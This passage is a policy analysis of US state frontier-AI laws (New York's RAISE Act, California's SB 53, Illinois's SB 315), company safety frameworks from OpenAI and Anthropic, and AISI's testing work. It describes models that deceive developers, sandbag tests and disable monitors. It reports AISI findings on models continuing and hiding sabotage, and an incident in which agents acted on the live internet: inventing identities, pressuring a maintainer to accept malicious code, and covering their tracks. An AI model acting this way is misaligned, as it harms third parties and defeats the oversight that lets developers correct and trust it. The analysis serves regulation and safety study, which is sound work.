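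The final text, which the New York State Legislature passed as S8828 (A9449 was the matching Assembly bill), uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Some changes made the law stricter. The threshold for mass harm fell from 100 victims to more than 50, and a model evading control became a recognised route to catastrophe. But stolen or escaped weights now count as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, and unrequested behaviour and failed controls are no longer separate incident categories.

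The amendment also removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and the duty to have safeguards. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The original expressly allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction, which could have stopped a deployment, but the final text provides only for penalties.

| Reading question | June 2025 bill | March 2026 text | Lost or gained |
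|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the model as a source of hostile or deceptive action? | Partly: unrequested behaviour, "escape" of weights, evading control | Yes: deceiving the developer, circumventing oversight | Gained explicit deception; lost unrequested behaviour |
| Does it allow that the model may falsify test evidence? | No, but others had to be able to repeat the tests | Only indirectly, if a test counts as one of the developer's controls | Gained a possible reporting duty; lost the repeatable records |
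| Must safeguards be shown to hold against the model? | No, but developers had to have safeguards and test for evasion of control | No; developers describe the safeguards they chose | Lost the duty to have safeguards |
| Does the duty begin with internal use? | Mostly, because "deploy" included use | Yes, through the framework and quarterly summaries | Gained specific attention to internal risk; lost the limits on risky use |
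| Does it rely on people noticing the problem? | Yes, with a deployment ban as a backstop | Yes | Lost the backstop |

### Which version distrusts the model more

Judging by its wording, the March text assumes an adversarial model. It describes a model that deceives its developer, whereas the June bill mentioned false and misleading statements only when developers made them.

A coding agent might openly switch off a monitor because the monitor slows it down, without being asked to and without anyone getting hurt. Under the June bill, this was unrequested behaviour and perhaps a critical failure of controls, so the developer had to report it if it was evidence of increased risk. Under the March text, the developer has nothing to report because the incident involves no deception or injury. If the agent hides what it did, both versions may apply, but the March text requires the developer to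 identify a "deceptive technique" and a *materially* increased risk. The June bill did not require the increase in risk to be material.

The March wording handles two cases better than the June wording. In the first, a user instructs a model to feed false reports to the developer's monitor. The June item on unrequested behaviour wouldn't apply, because a user requested it, although the June items on unauthorised use and failed controls might. The March item on deception applies whoever had the idea. The second case is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The model has, in a sense, done what the tester asked, so sandbagging fits awkwardly under June's "other than at the request of a user" and more easily under March's deception item.

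The June bill would probably have protected people better against a hostile model, though it never described one. It covered more of what such a model might do and required safeguards before anything went wrong. Hochul's complaint about specificity was still fair, since two engineers could easily disagree about what makes a failure "critical". The legislature could have addressed it by defining the broad categories more tightly and adding deception to them. Neither version required proof that safeguards work against a model trying to defeat them.

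### What New York adds to California

New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The more important difference may be when the reporting period starts, which in California is when the developer discovers an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) highlights New York's "reasonable belief" standard, under which the period can start before the developer is certain.

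Suppose a developer finds a 40-minute gap in an agent's activity log on 1 March. On 4 March, staff learn that the agent deleted the entries and used the gap to disable a monitor. On 25 March, the company finishes its investigation and concludes that this was a critical safety incident. If what staff learned on 4 March supports a reasonable belief that such an incident occurred, New York's reporting deadline is 7 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 25 March, which would give it until 9 April to report.

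New York's drafting leaves a loophole, though probably a small one. The 72 hours run from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has, and the Act doesn't specify that the earlier date counts. The company in the example could claim that it had until 28 March. A court would probably reject that claim because it would make the second trigger pointless, but the governor, in a December statement, described the deadline as running from "determining" that an incident occurred.

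The belief must also be that a *critical safety incident* has occurred, including that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A company therefore can't use an ongoing investigation as an excuse, but it can still decide that the event doesn't meet the definition. The shorter deadline doesn't apply to events outside that definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

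New York also requires a somewhat fuller account of how developers use models internally. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company, whereas California asks how they approach it. A statement of principles might satisfy California's wording, but a New York regulator could more easily insist on knowing which monitors cover which internal systems. Morrison Foerster considers the framework duties identical in the two states, so this difference may not matter in practice.

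The Act's biggest addition is an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers, that can make rules to implement the Act. Californian officials can only recommend changes to certain definitions. The New York office may also consider extra reporting requirements, including for information after incidents, so it could ask companies how a model got past its monitor. It could perhaps define "deceptive techniques" by their effect, as the EU Code does, so that companies wouldn't have to prove a model's intent. It probably couldn't bring back the June categories, because its rules can only implement the statute.

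The office also has some control over timing. A large developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, while in California it only has to give notice. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers owners, addresses and contact people, and does not require a safety test.

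### Another "person, entity, or factor"

The New York Act preserves developers' right to assert that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. The June 2025 bill had a nearly identical clause.

The Act doesn't make clear whether the model itself could be that "factor". It defines "person" to cover individuals, companies and other groups, which excludes models, but it doesn't define "entity" or "factor". "Factor" presumably adds something that is neither a person nor an entity, and a model's conduct fits the ordinary meaning of the word. The clause also covers harm from critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer. A developer deceived in this way could argue that it was the first party the model harmed.

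The word "another" points the other way. The developer trained the model and decided what it could access, so the model's conduct is hardly separate from the developer's. A "factor" could simply be a power cut or a fault in a customer's software. The June bill supports this narrower reading. It had a special rule for harm by an "intervening human actor", which counted against the developer only if it was foreseeable and preventable, among other conditions. There was no such rule for an intervening model. A model acting alone was instead one of the ways in which a developer could cause critical harm. (The legislature later dropped these provisions and kept the clause, so they are weaker evidence of what the final text means.)

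The narrower reading seems better, but the choice between readings has limited practical effect. The clause preserves an argument but doesn't ensure that it succeeds. The Attorney General can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish or report, makes false statements or breaks its own framework, and none of these violations depends on who caused the harm. The clause is more likely to come up if, say, a hospital sues a developer for negligence under other law. The developer could then argue that nobody could have foreseen the model's behaviour, but that would be difficult to reconcile with its published plan for models that circumvent oversight.

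If courts accepted the broader reading, the law would treat the model as an independent wrongdoer. That would make people less safe, because a company that can blame its model has less reason to contain it.

### Illinois's SB 315

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine says it uses "the same core regulatory template" as the California and New York laws. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the shared definitions, including the item on deceiving the developer. Illinois therefore also does not require a report when an agent openly switches off a monitor and hurts nobody.

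Illinois simplified New York's deadline. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that both states allow 72 hours, but in Illinois the period starts only on reasonable belief, so a company can't wait for its own formal determination. Illinois also left out the clause about other persons, entities and factors.

SB 315's main new requirement is that large developers hire an independent third-party auditor every year from 2028. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had pushed for audits in the two earlier laws without success. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Payment may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and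 a redacted copy.

### Whether the audit tests the model

Illinois's SB 315 requires an "independent audit of compliance" with its section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. The sponsor's page, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, comes closest to this wording, saying that auditors will assess compliance with the law. MeriTalk reports that the governor's office called it a safety audit of AI systems, and Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes "independent inspections of AI systems".

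An auditor can check many useful things under that heading. If a framework promises 400 sabotage tests before any internal use, the auditor can confirm that staff ran all 400, that the published figure of two successes matches the logs, and that a senior manager reviewed the results. But a model that deliberately failed most of the tests would leave the same records. Somebody would have to run different tests on the model to detect this, and the Act gives auditors access to "materials" without mentioning the model.

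The auditors' role can arguably be read more broadly. They get all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, and some promises in a framework may be impossible to verify without running the model. The requirement for expertise in model safety would also be odd if auditors only checked paperwork.

The scope of the audit is uncertain in another way. Incident reporting is in a different section from the one the auditor checks, so on a literal reading nobody audits whether the company reported a model that deceived it. The auditor can still look at the procedure, because the framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents. But another section lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead, provided those rules include audits of risk assessments and incident reporting "substantially equivalent" to the Act's own, so the legislature apparently believed that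 its audit covered both.

As written, the audit mainly tests the company's honesty. An auditor would examine the model itself only if the framework promises something that can't be checked any other way. The public will be able to tell whether an auditor examined the model, because each report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, subject to redaction.

### New York prepares for January 2027

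New York may test models more directly than Illinois, although the RAISE Act doesn't require audits. The state has set up a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks. Its staff could run tests that a model hasn't been given before. But the Act gives neither the centre nor the regulator a right of access to unreleased models, so the centre will presumably need companies' cooperation to test them.

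The new DFS office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Its first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that he was previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a security and compliance firm, and that the state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the Act. It's hard to judge whether that budget is enough, because the state hadn't announced how many people the office would eventually employ.

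Large developers can already use the state's registration portal and must register by 1 January. DFS has set quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, and on 17 November the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's compliance guide. Hochul has also said she is looking for ways to build on the Act. The office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, starting in January 2028.

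## Company safety frameworks that state law makes binding

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act let large developers choose their safeguards but require them to follow the frontier AI frameworks they publish. If a company's framework assumes that its model might work against the company, the state can therefore enforce the safeguards based on that assumption, at least until the company revises the framework.

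Companies had safety frameworks before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023 and counts twelve examples. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks were a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules.

### From a company's promise to a legal duty

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that no model may edit training code until an outside team has tried and failed to get sabotage past the company's reviewers. Neither state requires this promise, but it becomes enforceable in a few steps.

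1. The statute sets the topics. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists ten, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, and models that circumvent oversight during internal use.
2. The company decides what to promise on each topic. Here it chose the outside team.
3. The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, so it now owes the state an outside team.
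4. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework and of the other steps it took to fulfil it. Outsiders can compare these with the promise.
5. If the company skipped the outside team, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Claiming to have used one would be a separate violation.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. New York will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations, depending on severity, and gives private parties no right to sue over violations. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be about $15 million.

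New York's section on violations has no rule for counting them. If an untested model edits the training code on each of 90 days, the company may have broken its framework once or 90 times. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for one violation and $268 million for 90.

### How a company can withdraw a promise

The company can also delete the sentence about the outside team. Both states let developers change their frameworks, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. New York's section on frameworks sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require anyone to approve it, so it might be enough for the company to say that the tests delayed its engineers.

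A company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version, so the public version can be a month out of date. If the company drops the outside team on 1 March and the Attorney General finds a model editing the training code on 10 March, the company could claim that it was already following its new framework. The Attorney General could reasonably reply that the duty to publish would mean little if an unpublished version were binding.

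A legally binding framework is still better than a voluntary one. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because it prevents companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments. A company that changes its framework to place more trust in its model has to publish the change and give a reason.

But companies also have a reason to promise little, because they can be penalized for breaking a precise promise but probably not for breaking a vague one. They can also put their more ambitious promises in a separate document that they don't designate as their legal framework. The duty also covers other large developers, such as Google and Meta, but Anthropic and OpenAI make a useful comparison because each keeps one document for the law and another for its own policy.

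### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. The older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, according to OpenAI (2026).

The passage on internal use is very short. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". The last three words come from the statute. The document doesn't specify which cases or explain what OpenAI does differently in them. California might accept this as a description of an approach, but it seems to lack the detail New York demands.

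The framework has much more to offer on what a deceptive model could do. It sorts models into three tiers for loss of control:

- In the first tier, a model can deceive in narrow situations when heavily prompted, and may subtly underperform in a test if told to.
- A second-tier model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought. One example is a model that can plant hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review.
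- In the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect, or rule out, that the model is evading human control.

These tiers are based mostly on capability. A model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so" can belong in the second tier even if it has never done so unprompted, so the company can't rely on the model's past good behavior to keep it in the first tier.

The difficulty is finding out which tier a model is in. If OpenAI used five evaluation methods and a model fooled all of them, all five would place it in the first tier. The framework allows for some error. It treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound, and OpenAI has at times assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. But OpenAI's stated reason for doubting its tests is that techniques for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving. It doesn't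 mention that a model might deliberately underperform.

A prosecutor would also have trouble finding an enforceable commitment in the tiers. OpenAI describes them as "exploratory", apart from those on AI self-improvement, and attaches no particular safeguard to any of them. Elsewhere, the company says that it "may" ask outside experts for input and "may from time to time" run lighter tests, and it is hard to see how it could breach either statement.

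OpenAI's framework makes a firmer commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless added safeguards reduce that risk sufficiently. New York's legislature removed a similar rule when it amended the RAISE Act, but from January the state will be able to enforce OpenAI's version. OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, though, so the Attorney General would probably have to show that the company released a model against its own assessment.

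The framework also promises that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", where "egress" means outgoing connections. This appears under insider threats, next to the screening and training of staff. Unlike the EU Code, OpenAI's document doesn't name models as possible insiders, but a sandbox restrains a hostile model all the same. An outsider with access to the logs could check whether the company kept this promise, which makes it more useful than most of the text on loss of control. ("By default" does leave room for exceptions.)

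### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 before the law took effect. The company says the framework covers "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control" as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and sorts models into tiers by capability. "Sabotage" is a stronger word than any in OpenAI's list of risks because it suggests a model damaging the work it was given.

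Anthropic's most demanding language on misaligned models is in its other document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect on 8 July describes itself as voluntary and leaves legal requirements such as SB 53 to separate documents. The policy has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A model crosses it when its extensive access to sensitive assets and its capacity for subterfuge mean it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about its own safety.

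Past this threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not carry out such sabotage. The argument will probably combine several kinds of support. Restricted access, code review and monitoring can prevent sabotage even if the model is misaligned, provided the developer tests them properly. Evidence that the model lacks the ability or the tendency to commit sabotage is weaker, because it comes from tests whose results a deceptive model could fake.

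Under the policy, developers of even more capable models, which could automate AI research, should consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated "much of the key evidence". Neither state law has a provision this explicit.

But these demands appear in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following them unilaterally. The next column gives its own plan for misaligned models, which is to describe their capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the level of risk in regular Risk Reports. Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation too, but won't guarantee it because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

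| Document | Passage on internal use or oversight | What it relies on | Binding under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Applies "in some cases internally" to models circumventing oversight | Capability tiers, mostly exploratory | Yes |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Covers "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control" | Capability tiers | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, company plan | Reports on "capabilities and propensities, our monitoring practices" | Capability, propensity and disclosure | Probably not |
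| Same policy, industry recommendation | "Strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage" | An argument that can hold against a misaligned model, if it doesn't lean on propensity | Probably not, and Anthropic doesn't commit to it alone |

### The rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026

Anthropic's earlier promises were firmer. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI describes the original version as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

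The old policy also required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" once a model passed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but that it was getting harder to be confident about this. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy.

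The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought everyone should do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

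The collective action argument is a serious reason not to promise a pause, but a weaker reason not to promise a strong argument about sabotage, since a company can publish such an argument without stopping anything. The new policy keeps part of the commitment to make that argument. Its Risk Reports must assess each type of threat and discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the industry recommendations. Anthropic no longer promises in general to stop if the findings are bad. The main exception applies when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it has developed or is about to develop. Anthropic would then require the strong argument and delay its work as needed, for as long as it believed it had a significant lead.

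SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made this change, but it probably didn't apply, because the company had designated a separate document, its compliance framework, for SB 53. A prosecutor could object that Anthropic's label shouldn't decide which document the law covers. New York's Act, for example, defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the scaling policy. Anthropic could answer that it has supplied the required framework and that its voluntary scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, not the statutory one. Anthropic has the better argument, because the laws refer to a developer's framework in the singular and nothing forbids a company from having other policies.

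Anthropic could have dropped the pause even if the scaling policy had been the binding document. It would have needed to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and Anthropic (2026) announced the new version on the day it took effect.

The policy then changed four more times by 8 July. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. One of the July changes replaced this with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely. That reason is sensible, and a duty to justify changes wouldn't have prevented this one either.

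The voluntary policy is still partly subject to state law. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. The company could face a penalty if a Risk Report claimed that people reviewed every change a model made to the training code when they hadn't. This rule would not penalize the company merely for abandoning a plan it had honestly intended to carry out.

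### OpenAI's call for safety cases

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in 2026, at least in public. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company acknowledged its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them. It tightened controls on its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cyber test. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful behaviour. In September it said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue.

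Such a requirement would apply earlier than most of the state laws' duties, which focus on release and internal use. The earlier start matters because a model can do harm during training, as Alibaba's agent ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency.

The extent to which the requirement would treat the model as untrusted depends on what evidence would satisfy it. Suppose a developer argues that a half-trained model is safe to keep training because it failed 95 of 100 sabotage tasks. If the model could have passed 60 of them but deliberately held back, the argument fails, even though the safety case looks complete. Another developer might assume that the model can pass all 100 tasks and show that the developer's safeguards would still contain the damage. Both have written a safety case, but only the second fully adopts the premise that the model can't be trusted.

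The statement alone doesn't bind OpenAI under SB 53, and it won't under the RAISE Act, because those laws enforce a company's framework and a call for a requirement isn't part of one. The ban on misleading statements doesn't make it binding either, because a view about what the rules should be isn't a claim about how OpenAI manages its own risks. The ban could well apply if OpenAI announced that it had prepared a safety case for each run when it hadn't.

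The binding framework from May contains a weaker version of the idea. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It doesn't promise to do this before a training run continues, or to show that the justification would hold if the model deceived its testers. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to web pages, detected a formatting-only update to the framework's page on 10 September. OpenAI could bind itself to its own proposal by adding a sentence to the framework and publishing the new version with a reason for the change.

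### Whether the statutes have a premise of their own

One can object that a law which enforces whatever a company writes makes no assumption of its own about models. How strictly it guards against a model depends on how much the company trusts that model. Two developers could give the same untested model the same access to their servers, and only the one that had promised not to would break the law. On this view, one should ask whether each company assumes an adversarial model, not whether SB 53 does.

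Both statutes require the framework to address models that circumvent oversight. A developer whose framework omits the subject has not complied, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty for that alone. The legislatures evidently thought models were likely enough to circumvent oversight that every large developer needed a plan for it.

The reply is correct but establishes little. A company could write in its framework that it trains its models to respect oversight, rates the risk of circumvention as low and reviews the rating every year. That framework would address the subject while relying entirely on the model's good behaviour. California might well accept it. New York could demand more detail about how the company arrived at its rating, but the detail could consist of tests in which the model behaved well. The statutes require companies to assess this hazard and describe how they manage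 it, but they don't require proof that the plan works.

Other topics on the list rely on accurate test results. New York requires a company to describe how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it applies safeguards "based on the results", so a sandbagging model might never trigger the safeguards. The topic of circumventing oversight isn't tied to test results, so a careful company could choose to promise there that certain safeguards apply whatever the model scored.

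If the state ran the tests or licensed the testers, officials rather than companies would have to decide how much a low score proves when the model may have scored low on purpose. Anthropic has proposed a federal framework that would include catastrophic-risk testing and the licensing of evaluators.

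## Guidance from the British and American AI institutes

Britain and the United States employ officials who test frontier models and must judge how much the results prove. The British officials work at AISI, which has existed since November 2023. The American officials work at a centre inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. That centre was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name is in line with a recent executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

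Neither body makes law, and companies are free to ignore the advice of both.

### How voluntary advice reaches a regulated company

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the developers' goodwill. It also depends on the American government's. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, mentions reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

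When companies share a model with AISI, they can use its findings to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. This is the quickest way for the institute's work to have an effect, and it doesn't require a law.

Binding rules can also draw on the institutes' work. The EU Code refers to the international network of AI safety institutes. AISI reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice in evaluation. If the network agreed on a good way to detect sandbagging, the AI Office could cite it as evidence of what "state of the art" testing now requires.

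The American state laws require companies' frameworks to address national and international standards. If a developer writes in its framework that it limits its agents' network access as NIST recommends, and then breaks that promise, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty, even though NIST can't enforce the recommendation. It is less clear whether voluntary guidance counts as a "standard". A company could reasonably argue that a list of recommended practices is less formal than a standard.

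The British government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan said the changes would include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses. California doesn't require reports of near misses, so the British duty could be broader, depending on which organisations it covers and how Parliament defines an incident.

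### Safety cases

AISI's main contribution to the question of what developers should have to prove is its work on safety cases. It took its definition of these structured arguments from a British defence standard, which requires them to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The environment matters a lot for AI agents, because an argument that a model is safe on a sealed server doesn't show that it is safe with internet access.

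In 2024, AISI planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. It considered capability tests enough only while models were too weak to escape human control. The developer of a stronger model needs another reason to believe the model is safe, and a safety case requires the developer to write that reason down.

The evidence can include theoretical arguments for why a safeguard works, experiments, and facts about the company and the setting where it uses the model. It can also include failed attempts to break the safeguards. In that case, AISI says the developer must show that the people who tried were capable and had a good incentive to succeed.

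The condition strongly affects how much a failed attack proves. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's monitoring has a serious hole. If a red team would find it only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that a hole exists to about 44%. If the team would find it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9%. A regulator who reads only that "the red team found nothing" can't tell these two cases apart.

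AISI acknowledged that the method was incomplete. It didn't think anyone could yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2024, because researchers disagreed on basic questions, such as whether people can use AI systems to supervise more capable ones. It therefore proposed sketching parts of a case in detail, even if writers had to guess some specifics, because readers can find holes in a detailed argument more easily than in a vague one. Its partners included Apollo Research, GovAI and Redwood Research, which studies AI control.

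AISI's work includes safety cases that assume the model can be trusted and others that assume it cannot. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. That argument would fail if the model were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in tests. An example safety case from May 2025 covers safeguards against misuse, where the adversary is a person. AISI has also co-written research on how to evaluate safeguards against a model that deliberately refuses to cooperate, which fully adopts the premise that the model is untrusted.

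Companies have begun to use safety cases without being legally required to. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes.

### Testing models for sabotage

Some of AISI's own tests look for a model that works against its developer, which goes further than most of the rules do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether advanced systems "reliably follow intended goals". AISI placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. It says such sabotage might involve, for example, weakening a future model's safety restrictions, planting subtle bugs in the software that oversees it, or poisoning its training data.

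In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported the results of a larger version of the test. AISI collaborated with Anthropic to test four Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anthropic supplied the last two before their release.

The first part of the test had 297 scenarios, each a complete research task for the model to carry out with no human involvement. The scenarios varied in the purpose and method of the research and in whether the work threatened the model's own continued operation. Other AI models graded the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed the grading.

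AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by any of the four models. The graders flagged a few cases, but the reviewers attributed these to grading errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas Souly and colleagues found in the earlier round that Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused.

This is good news, but it doesn't rule out rare sabotage. If AISI had run each scenario once, and the scenarios were a fair sample of real work, finding no sabotage in 297 attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a company that gave a model 10,000 research tasks a day could face about 100 acts of sabotage a day.

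In the second part, AISI tested whether models would correct or continue sabotage that was already under way. A separate model wrote realistic records of an AI researcher reasoning about sabotage and starting to carry it out. AISI cut these records off at various points and had the tested model continue from there.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Hid it, among continued cases where the record included reasoning about sabotage |
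|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | Not applicable |

"Hid it" means the model reasoned about sabotage in its chain of thought but presented its work to the user as harmless. If the 65% rate held for all the cases in which Mythos Preview continued, it would continue the sabotage in about 70 of 1,000 such records and disguise it in about 45 of those. A supervisor who read only the finished work would probably miss those 45.

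The second part is weaker evidence about what a model would do on its own, because a model in real use may never be partway through someone else's sabotage. It is still useful, though. AISI notes that a company using several models might have one take over work that another has begun, and would want the model taking over to report any sabotage. Researchers don't yet know whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

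The more serious limitation, which applies to both parts, is that all four models could reliably distinguish AISI's scenarios from records of real use when asked. A model trying to look trustworthy could therefore have done so, although this doesn't show that the four models noticed the difference without being asked or behaved better because of it. AISI declined to conclude that these models would never undermine safety work in real conditions.

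Models may also learn who is testing them. In a separate experiment that AISI reported the same month, an agent in a sandbox identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, even though AISI had taken some measures to prevent this.

### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's own tests

Three months later, AISI's agents acted against real people during a cyber exercise, which AISI describes in its *Incident Report* (2026). The agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, and AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse so that it could measure the most the models could do.

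In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

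The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI noticed the activity only because its general security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI staff ended all the runs within an hour of that alert on 28 July. The agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it went undetected for up to three days.

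Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%), but these percentages aren't reliable rates for each model because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. AISI rightly declined to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

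The causes are also mixed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits, which may have pushed it towards more drastic methods. AISI hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people, and it isn't certain when they understood that their actions were real. But agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

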